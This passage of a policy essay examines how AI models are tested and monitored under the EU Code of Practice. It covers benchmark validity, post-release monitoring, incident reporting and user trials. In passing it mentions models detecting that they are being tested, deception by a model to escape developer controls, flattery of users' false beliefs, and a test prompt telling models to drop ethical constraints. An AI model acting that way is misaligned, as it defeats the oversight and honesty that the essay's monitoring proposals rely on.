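Other benchmarks have similar problems to BBQ's. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

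Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This would matter a great deal if a law set a threshold. For example, if the limit for a dangerous ability were 80% and a model answered 158 of 200 questions correctly (79%), the margin of error would be nearly 6 percentage points in either direction, so nobody could be confident that the model's true ability was below the limit.

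Taking questions from convenient sources can also distort a test. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it does not measure how well the model handles larger numbers.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because two experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately. The sample covers only published academic benchmarks, and developers' unpublished tests may be better or worse.

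Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models in a similar order. They set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared the rankings on the other 48. Benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge usually agreed with one another. Benchmarks of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content often disagreed, even when they shared a label. In many cases the correlation between their rankings was close to zero or negative.

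How a benchmark was scored sometimes affected its ranking of models more than what it tested. Two benchmarks tended to produce similar rankings when an AI model graded free-form answers on both, even if one tested reasoning and the other tested refusal.

Bias may consist of several tendencies that do not go together, in which case two sound benchmarks could rank the same models differently, so these results do not prove that the safety benchmarks are badly made. The method can also support a benchmark. Researchers developed tests of "over-refusal" to catch models that turn down harmless requests, and models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on these tests, as one would expect. But a law that only told developers to "test for bias" would let them choose among benchmarks that give conflicting results about which models are biased.

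### How well public benchmarks cover the Code's risks

A valid benchmark is also little use to a regulator if it measures something the law is not concerned with. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six public benchmarks, containing 194,955 questions in total, with the Code's list of capabilities and tendencies that can lead to systemic risk. The largest, MMLU, consists of exam-style questions on 57 subjects. The others were BBQ, TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA, Big Bench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam.

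The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide which of 13 capabilities and nine tendencies each question tested. They chose it from three AI models because its labels agreed best with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, or present false or unsupported information as fact, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. These shares overlap because a question can have several labels. Only 31 questions concerned offensive cyber abilities, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research, all of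 which are central to the risk of losing control of a model.

Developers test for these dangers with separate, dedicated tests, while the six benchmarks mostly cover general knowledge and reasoning. Prandi and colleagues' survey of developers' reports includes one such dedicated test, SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but the team left it out of the six. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations from specialists such as METR and Apollo Research. Their results support the conclusion that a developer could not show compliance with the Code using these public benchmarks alone.

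The study also shows how easily a broad label can mislead. It counts questions relevant to harmful manipulation as equal to 88.2% of the six benchmarks' total, but the team reached that figure by adding up questions on hallucination, bias and several other subjects. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The hallucination category includes tens of thousands of MMLU questions on the grounds that a wrong factual answer is a hallucination, even though getting a history question wrong is not manipulation.

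In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) selected benchmarks that fit the Code's risks more closely. They used them to build the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, a public website launched in September 2026 that grades 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 safety benchmarks, sorted by the four specified risks. They tested the models on each item in its original form, in four variations (such as a paraphrase or a more casual wording), and in a scenario with invented documents and a role for the model.

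Scores fell 14 to 37 points when the team counted only a model's worst result on each item instead of its average across the variations and the scenario. Part of this drop would occur even if no condition were harder than another. A model that responded safely 90% of the time, independently in each of five conditions, would average 90 but have a worst-case score of about 59.

Qwen 3.7 Flash and GLM 5 scored 81 and 80 points on the original items, but in the scenarios Qwen fell to 64 and GLM rose to 86. A regulator that saw only the original scores would have thought the two models about equally safe.

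The rewriting has validity problems of its own. A human rater judged that 83% of 96 sampled rewrites still tested the same harm as the original item. The share was only 67% for items on manipulation, and 50% for manipulation items that were paraphrased or changed in tone. One published scenario adds an instruction to work without "ethical constraints" to the original item. A lower score in that scenario could mean that the model follows such instructions, rather than that it becomes less safe in realistic settings.

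Readers could easily mistake the index for a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance, though Emmerson and colleagues do not present it as one. In a small survey, 20 of 21 users said they understood what the scores represented, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

### Whether legislators should wait for better tests

The obvious objection to putting validity first is that it could mean having no rules. Researchers can always improve a test of an abstract concept, so a company that disliked a legal duty could always ask for more time. Wallach and colleagues admit that there is no definitive answer to how valid a test must be. They say only that we should require stronger evidence when the stakes are higher.

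Measurement researchers do not necessarily want to delay regulation. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their findings to argue against safety evaluations, but say they intend the opposite. Prandi and colleagues tell developers that waiting for perfect benchmarks is "not a viable strategy". The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

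A mandate could also lead developers to fund better tests. They have little commercial reason to fund evaluations that neither customers nor regulators ask for. Checking a benchmark can be fairly cheap. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on one type of advanced chip, which is very little for a frontier developer. Experiments with thousands of people cost far more, but the Code encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure.

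This reply is convincing only if the regulator cares about the quality of the test. If it accepts any published score under the heading "manipulation", a developer has no reason to pay for the three-group experiment when the one-message study is enough to comply. Developers might even prefer the weaker test, because it is less likely to find a problem. A duty to test would then mostly produce more scores of doubtful meaning.

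How valid a test needs to be also depends on how its result is used. A crude biology quiz may be good enough to justify a closer look at any model that scores highly, because the worst outcome of a false alarm is some unnecessary work. The same quiz is a poor basis for releasing a model that scores badly, because the model might still help with laboratory work the quiz didn't cover. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, recommends a tiered approach along these lines, which combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks and reserves the costlier safety evaluations for some models. It says the available benchmarks for the Code's four risks are still in development. The Code's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models is harder to defend, because under it a low score on a lightweight benchmark helps excuse the developer from further checks.

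Legislators could therefore pursue both valid and mandatory tests by introducing requirements in stages. They could immediately require developers to publish their definition of each risk, explain how the test follows from it, and report any evidence that the test works. This would cost little compared with the tests themselves. Legislators could later set binding thresholds for the tests shown to be valid. The Code already gives regulators some of the information they would need to check the tests. Developers must tell the AI Office how they scored each relevant evaluation and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. An official who found trivia questions among the samples for a manipulation test could ask the developer to explain them.

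Someone also has to revise the tests as models and their uses change. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* supports this gradual approach, also concluding from other safety fields that researchers must keep refining their metrics and that AI evaluation needs institutions and shared norms. Under the Code, developers must reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year, which would be a good time to replace tests that have not worked.

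Requiring tests to be valid doesn't favour the capability layer over the other two. Many safety benchmarks would fail a strict validity requirement, while some studies of users would do fairly well. Psychologists have checked depression questionnaires against clinical interviews, so a trial of the chatbot that slightly raised depression among its users could use one of those. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a newer concept, and researchers would first have to agree on how it differs from frequent use.

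## The case for monitoring and field tests after release

Even a large trial with a well-tested depression questionnaire will probably miss a harm that affects one user in a million, and it cannot find effects that do not exist yet. People may take months to become dependent on a chatbot. Employers need time to reorganise work around a new model, and other companies may connect it to tools that its developer never tried. These are the main reasons for placing a developer's heaviest duties after release.

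Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that risks arise from actual use, so pre-release information cannot fully predict them. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reach a similar conclusion in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They consider pre-release tests valuable but point out that most take place in controlled settings. A model can also give different answers to the same question, and some models have detected that they were being tested.

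### What a trial of 3,000 people can rule out

Suppose a developer gives a new chatbot to 3,000 volunteers and none of them suffers a particular serious harm, such as a psychotic episode triggered by the chatbot. The true rate may still be above zero. If the harm affected one user in 1,000, the chance that all 3,000 volunteers would escape it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000, which could mean as many as 100,000 cases among 100 million users.

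A quick way to get this bound is to divide three by the number of people observed.

| Users observed without a single case | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases this would allow among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

No developer is likely to recruit 3 million volunteers before release, but a popular chatbot has far more users than that. The bound is a worst case, and the true number of cases could be zero. But the calculation assumes that the volunteers resemble later users, the trial lasts long enough for the harm to develop, and someone would recognise it. If volunteers are healthier than the public, the real risk could exceed the bound.

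With enough users, a company can observe rare events, but counting them doesn't show whether its product caused them. Suppose 20 in 100,000 people would have a first psychotic episode each year without using a chatbot. Among 100 million users, that makes 20,000 episodes. If the chatbot caused another 1,000, the company would count 21,000. It could not detect the increase unless it knew the normal rate among its users to within a few per cent or had a comparison group.

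### What the Code requires after release

Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires developers to monitor their models once they are on the market, including in the developers' own products, such as chatbots. As with evaluations, the information they collect need not concern the model's effects, so a company could concentrate on tracking new ways of getting round its safeguards without surveying users.

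The measure lists 11 example methods, including collecting feedback from users, offering anonymous reporting channels, paying people who find faults, holding regular discussions with affected groups, watching public forums for patterns of use, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and supporting independent research on the model's effects. Developers must take the list into account, but the Code does not require them to use any particular method.

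The monitoring has to help the developer judge whether each systemic risk is still acceptable and whether its report to the AI Office needs updating. A developer must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this regular update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. A substantial change in how people use the model should still lead to an update, but the developer has to notice the change first.

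Measure 3.5 does not require a developer to look for depression if the developer has left it off its list of systemic risks. But developers use monitoring results when they draw up the next list, so user feedback about one risk could alert them to another.

Developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and they can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. They do not have to provide this access for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

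This would give outside testers much more than the few days of questions and answers they often get before a release. But the Code gives them access to models, while studying users requires records of use or the users themselves. A psychologist with the least restricted version of a chatbot could discover how readily it flatters people, but not whether its 50 million users were sleeping less.

### Reporting incidents

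The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, counted from when a developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 days for a death. It has 15 days for other serious harm, including harm to a person's mental health, and for breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

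A developer may therefore have to report serious psychological harm to one user even though nobody required it to test for such harm. California's law is much narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the four kinds of "critical safety incident" it covers: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; and deception by a model to escape its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's amended act uses the same definition.

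Deception of this kind is reportable in California even if nobody has been harmed, whereas the AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred. Other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. If a pharmacist notices that a chatbot has recommended ten times the correct dose, and the patient never takes it, regulators will probably not hear about the error.

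Reports also depend on somebody connecting the harm with the model. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service failures, which software should detect more easily than one user's gradual withdrawal from friends. An incident system might receive few reports about the chatbot that slightly raised depression among its users, or thousands that investigators could not distinguish from coincidence.

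### What governments could ask companies for

Stein and colleagues want governments to combine incident reports with data on where and how people use AI. They divide this information into three kinds, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same division.

| Information | Usual source | Example | Possible use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and use of models | Companies that host models | Amount of use by industry or region | Finding heavy reliance in a critical sector | May reveal commercial opportunities to competitors |
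| Use of applications | Companies that build products | Share of requests about therapy or job applications | Deciding which uses need attention first | Commercially sensitive |
| Use of applications | Users who agree to share chats | Anonymised conversations | Studying flattery, overreliance and failed safeguards | People who agree may differ from other users |
| Incidents and impacts | Developers | Number of accounts closed for misuse | Measuring misuse and the strength of safeguards | A company may look better by detecting less |
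| Incidents and impacts | Affected people, surveys and official statistics | Injuries, employment rates | Finding harm that companies do not see | The cause is often uncertain |

One kind of data is often of little use alone. Figures from hosts might show that recruiters in many companies rely on the same two or three models. If tests then found that one of these models marked down applicants with certain names, officials would know that the same people might be getting turned down at all these companies. Complaints from individual applicants would probably not reveal that pattern.

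Governments could begin by asking for a few statistics, such as the number of users, and request more as they learn what is useful. Voluntary requests are quick, but the most cooperative companies may supply most of the data. Stein and colleagues suggest modelling a compulsory system on the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which allows the national statistics office to require data from businesses. They describe their list as preliminary and do not test whether it would have exposed any harm sooner.

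### Analysing conversations without reading them

Records of conversations are the most informative of these sources and the most private. Developers already publish some anonymised categories of use, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades them on how much they disclose about the amount and nature of use. To protect privacy, an AI model could summarise each conversation without names or places and group similar summaries. Staff would see only groups drawn from at least, say, 1,000 accounts.

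A company could learn in this way that late-night conversations about loneliness had doubled, but not whether those users had become lonelier, because the method is designed to discard the information needed to follow a person over time. To find that out, researchers would need users to agree to answer questionnaires and have the answers linked to their conversations. Sidhu and colleagues point out that anonymising the data does not remove the privacy risk completely, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details from it.

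Searching logs for rare events is also difficult because even an accurate filter can flag far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 encourages self-harm, and an automated filter catches 99% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, the filter would find 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to read about 100 private conversations for each real case. A filter that flagged fewer conversations would protect more people's privacy and save reviewers time, but it would miss more of the dangerous ones.

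### NIST's work on field tests and monitoring

Field tests, in which ordinary people use a system under realistic conditions, can provide some of the information missing from logs. NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) combines them with model testing, which checks whether an application can do what its maker claims, and red teaming, which puts it under stress (*ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan*, 2024).

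Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The pilot used three harmless tasks to represent more serious risks. Discussing television series without giving away the plot represented the task of protecting private or dangerous information. Planning meals around allergies and preferences represented the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and planning travel represented the risk of confidently stating falsehoods.

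Model testers used a fixed script, which had eight prompts for the meal planner, including requests for burgers suitable for someone with coeliac disease and for burgers "the more raw, the better". Red-teamers tried to make the applications break their rules. Field testers first chatted about any topic they liked, then planned a meal or a trip of their own or asked about a series. Afterwards they rated the information and how likely they were to act on it. Trained annotators also assessed 508 of the conversations.

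NIST (2025) combined these judgements into scores from 0 to 10 for how far an application fell short of being valid and reliable. Higher scores mean more risk. It published three examples:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

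The rows can't be compared with one another because each concerns a different application and task. Within the rows, model testing gave the lowest risk score for A and B and the highest for C. A company that had only tested the model would therefore have judged A and B less risky, and C more risky, than one that had watched people use them. Part of the difference may come from the choice of prompts, since a few unusual requests for burgers can have a large effect on the results of a short script.

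Users and annotators also disagreed. In the field test of the travel planner, the users' ratings produced a risk score of 1.67, while the annotators' produced 3.06. For television spoilers, the users' score was higher, at 5.00 against 3.58. In 111 of 741 initial judgements, the annotators could not determine whether an application had broken its rules by revealing something forbidden or withholding something allowed.

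ARIA shows that a public body can run all three kinds of test on the same product, but its field tests are not monitoring after release. NIST describes their conditions as "pseudo-real world", and the tests did not track whether testers later cooked the meal or whether it made them ill. The tests mostly belong to the human-interaction layer, although NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* says that later work may study broader effects, such as those on the workforce.

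NIST's ARIA programme is still active. NIST lists a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, dated 18 September 2026, and in August it published a draft of the wider *TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) for comment. ARIA does not certify products, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Governments also do not always publish their test results. An ARIA red-teaming exercise in October 2024 found 139 new ways to break AI systems, but NIST did not publish the findings, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*).

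For their report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people experience it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, and they had not settled who should monitor, how often, or how much to automate. A law that only told companies to "monitor effects" would therefore be as vague as one that told them to "test for bias".

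### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can limit the damage from rare harms by releasing a model to a few people first. One of the Code's example safety measures is to start with vetted users only, without releasing the downloadable weights, and to expand access gradually as monitoring results come in. Developers must take appropriate safety measures, but they do not have to choose this one.

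Suppose a harm affects one user in 20,000. A first stage with 3,000 users would have only a 14% chance of producing a case. A second stage with 100,000 users would produce five on average, with a 99% chance of at least one. If the company noticed these cases and stopped the rollout, it would avoid most of the 5,000 cases that a release to 100 million people would have caused. This works only if the harm appears quickly and the early users resemble the later ones. For example, a stage limited to vetted software developers wouldn't reveal much about the effects on lonely teenagers.

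Staged release could also provide the comparison group that ordinary monitoring lacks. If a company randomly chose which half of 116,000 applicants got access first, the groups would be large enough to detect the rise in depression from the earlier example. But that rise took a year to appear, and few companies would make people wait that long. Applicants on the waiting list might also use a rival chatbot, so the trial would mainly compare two products. A more practical experiment would randomly switch a single feature, such as the chatbot's memory of past conversations, on or off for users who had agreed to take part.

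### The comparison with medicines

Drug regulation combines trials before approval with surveillance afterwards. Trials often include no more than a few thousand people, so rare side effects may appear only when many patients take the drug. Stein and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration links individual doctors' observations with data on the whole population. The agency can then add a warning to the label or, in extreme cases, take the drug off the market. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which advocates independent certification of AI, contrasts this with the United States' lack of any standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures.

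The comparison with drugs is weaker for finding the cause of a harm. A prescription records which drug a patient received, at what dose and when. Doctors know that drugs have side effects and may suspect one when a patient falls ill, but a doctor treating depression may never ask about chatbots. A tablet also keeps the same composition for years, while a developer can change a model several times a year. By the time researchers have collected enough cases, the version responsible may no longer be in use.

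In other respects AI companies are better placed than drug companies. They can record every conversation automatically and compare two versions of a product across many thousands of users. If they run the model on their own servers, they can also replace a faulty version for everyone within hours.

Drug companies must also complete human trials before they can sell a drug. The comparison therefore supports using surveillance in addition to studies of users before release, not in place of them. Surveillance also does not always work well. Stein and colleagues call it "at least partly effective" in other industries and warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality. In hospitals, incident reporting works best when reports lead to standard corrective action.

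### Harm that arrives before detection

Monitoring detects harm, or signs of it, only after people have begun to use a model, which is too late if the model has helped someone release a pathogen. The incident deadlines do not change this, because they start only when the developer learns that its model was involved. Capability tests before release are therefore still necessary for catastrophic misuse, even if monitoring provides better evidence about most everyday harms.

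Monitoring and correcting a model after release is harder when anyone can download its weights. A developer that discovers a serious problem can withdraw its official copy but cannot fix or delete the copies that other people have made. It also receives no records from copies run on private hardware, although many people use downloadable models through cloud companies, which can still supply some data. A developer could keep the model on its own servers for the first few months and publish the weights only if monitoring found nothing serious. This would delay the benefits to researchers and small companies that rely on open models.

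Developers also see little of what happens inside other companies' products. OpenAI develops and hosts the models behind ChatGPT and runs the application, so it is well placed to monitor all three. But when Duolingo built a language-learning service on GPT-4, Duolingo dealt with the learners. A model's developer might see the job applications that pass through a recruitment tool, but only the employer knows whom it hired, and both the employer and the company that built the tool may expect confidentiality. Measure 3.5 requires monitoring only within the developer's own products. For other products, the Code directs developers to make it easier for the companies and users involved to report serious incidents.

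Monitoring the developer's own chatbot would still cover a great many users. Companies that sell or use specialised products would have to take on at least part of the duty to monitor those products for harms.

### Use inside the company before release

A duty that begins at release can also begin too late because developers use new models themselves first. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that these internal versions often have fewer safeguards and more access than the public ones. The internal versions may read and change the company's code or start training runs for other models. OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August 2026, which suggests that the company took such risks seriously.

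Existing rules cover this period only in part. The Code requires developers to run lighter tests at intervals during development and to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, but the detailed report to the AI Office isn't due until the model goes on the market. California requires regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper object that regulators don't receive the underlying test data and have no independent way to check the summaries. Outsiders can't provide that check either, because a model that only employees use produces no customer complaints or press reports.

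The reasons for monitoring a model in use also apply when a company's own employees use it, so it would be better for the duty to monitor to begin with the first substantial use by anyone, including employees. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes regular reports on internally used models, regardless of when the models are released. Companies could give the more sensitive details confidentially to regulators or to outside evaluators such as METR.

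## Do test results predict what happens when people use a model?

Regulators would have less need for user studies and monitoring if a test before release could predict how a model will affect the people who use it. A developer could run such a test in days without recruiting participants. The four views disagree first about how close today's tests come to making such predictions.

Trials with human participants can help answer this question. In the most useful design, researchers give a model to some people but not to similar people, and also test the model alone on the same tasks. Most trials don't test the model alone, so their results have to be compared with benchmarks that use different tasks. If the trial and benchmark results disagree, the reason may be the different tasks rather than people's use of the model.

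### The "evaluation gap"

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that performance in pre-release tests "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk", a problem they call the evaluation gap. The gap comes from benchmarks that measure the wrong thing, failures that nobody thought to test for, and the way people use models. They cite research in which a model's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how well people performed with its help.

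In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as agreeing with a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms appear only after release. But these errors are in the text the models write, so testers could find them by asking better questions, without involving users. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust standard benchmarks but less reason to require trials with people.

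The other is a medical study in which, according to the review, models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 "real interactions". The people involved seem to have been professionals testing the product, although the phrase suggests patients. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, the paper behind the figure, describes a method inspired by red teaming in which 6,234 licensed American clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, took part. Bhimani (2025), the chief medical officer of Hippocratic AI, which developed the method, wrote that these clinicians evaluated 307,038 calls with the company's AI. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which appears to come from the same company, counts clinicians' test calls separately from live interactions with patients.

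The study is therefore evidence that experts testing on a very large scale find faults that benchmarks miss. It can't show what patients do with the advice. A nurse testing a medical chatbot knows which symptoms matter and will probably mention them, but a patient may not.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

A trial led by researchers at the University of Oxford, published in 2026, comes closest to the ideal design. It involved 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to decide what kind of care was appropriate and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Some had help from one of three language models, and a control group did not.

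A revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the models did well on medical scenarios when they worked alone. But people who used the models chose appropriate care no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. Participants and models gave each other incomplete information, and participants had trouble using the models' suggestions.

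An accurate model can still produce poor results. Suppose a model gives the right advice 95% of the time when it has all the facts, users mention the decisive symptom in 70% of conversations, and they follow correct advice 70% of the time. If every other case goes wrong, only about 47% of users end up with suitable care (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.70). Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would add two percentage points. If the model asked better questions and 90% of users mentioned the symptom as a result, the total would rise to about 60%, but exam questions that supply all the facts cannot measure how well a model asks for them.

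A model that does well on its own doesn't necessarily help people with medical training reason better. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, also described in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, the language model performed strongly alone, but physicians with access to it did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than those with conventional resources.

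The Oxford participants made decisions about imaginary illnesses. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or might go to hospital whatever a chatbot advised. The trial also used older models than people use now, and nobody appears to have repeated it with newer ones.

Researchers have tested newer models on medical questions, but without patients. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) covers six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and re-examines an earlier study of triage, the task of judging how urgently someone needs care. The earlier study reported that AI advice underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That figure came from only four case descriptions, two about asthma attacks and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each description had 16 variants, and the advice was not urgent enough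 in 33 of the 64.

For the new tests, the researchers rewrote 60 case descriptions in a patient's voice and had a second physician check that the facts and the urgency had not changed. They concluded that a test's format, as well as the model's ability, affects how often the model appears to fail. A regulator could therefore get two different failure rates for the same model before any patient had used it. The Oxford result depended on how well models get the facts from a confused or frightened person, and these tests don't show whether newer models are better at that.

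Testing a model on realistic questions does not show how its answers affect the people who use it. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians rated 888 answers from four chatbots, including GPT-4o, and judged 5% to 13% of them unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The share of patients who come to harm could be lower, because some will ignore bad advice, or higher, because some will misread good advice.

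Only 5% of studies of language models in healthcare use real patient data, according to a review cited in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025). *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, October 2026) describes a single-hospital study funded by Google's parent company. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six. With 98 patients, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3%. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better off than with an ordinary appointment.

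### Experienced programmers

Programming is a useful contrast because models do very well on its benchmarks and researchers can time people at work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR studied 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects.

The programmers listed tasks they wanted to do in their projects, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI for each task. The study covered 246 tasks and compared each programmer's work with AI to their own work without it. When they could use AI, they mostly chose a code editor called Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

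After adjusting for task difficulty, the researchers found that tasks took 19% longer on average with AI than without it, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted large time savings.

This matters for user studies as well as for benchmarks. A questionnaire would have wrongly shown that the programmers were faster, because they thought they were. Studies of effects on users need to measure outcomes directly where they can, instead of relying on users' impressions.

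The programmers knew their projects very well, having worked on them for five years on average, and the projects had strict standards for new code. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't mean that AI is unhelpful in other settings. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 96 Google engineers in which AI shortened the time spent on one complex task, by 21% according to Becker and colleagues. The Google engineers all did the same task, whereas the open-source programmers chose their own.

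Benchmarks typically use self-contained tasks and grade the code automatically, but a real project also needs code that fits its style and comes with documentation. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent wrote code that worked but still needed considerable human effort before a project could use it. The choice of tasks therefore probably explains some of the difference between benchmark scores and the slowdown, and a better benchmark could reduce that difference.

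METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original study. Tasks took those ten 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). They took the new recruits 4% less time (range 15% less to 9% more), and both ranges include no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because the coin toss might have required them to work without AI. The experiment also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably put off more people. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

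If programmers withhold the tasks that AI would speed up most, an experiment's results can leave out most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI would save 5 minutes on each of six tasks and 75 minutes on each of the other four. If the programmer submits only the first six, the measured saving is 5%, although AI would cut the time for all ten by 33%.

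METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Epoch AI, a research group, found evidence of the same trend in contributions to the public code of OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced more than an experienced programmer could in 24 hours without AI. However, Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long the work would have taken, and it had no comparison group.

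The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore no longer a good description of how AI affects programmers. The estimate changed a lot in about a year. This is a problem for anyone who wants the law to require user trials, because trial results can go out of date as quickly as benchmark scores and cost far more to replace.

### People who talk to a chatbot every day

It is less clear what a capability test would contain for loneliness and dependence than for medical advice and programming, which have right answers or at least a completion time to measure. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied loneliness and dependence directly in a four-week trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day.

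The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, each combining a chatbot format (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

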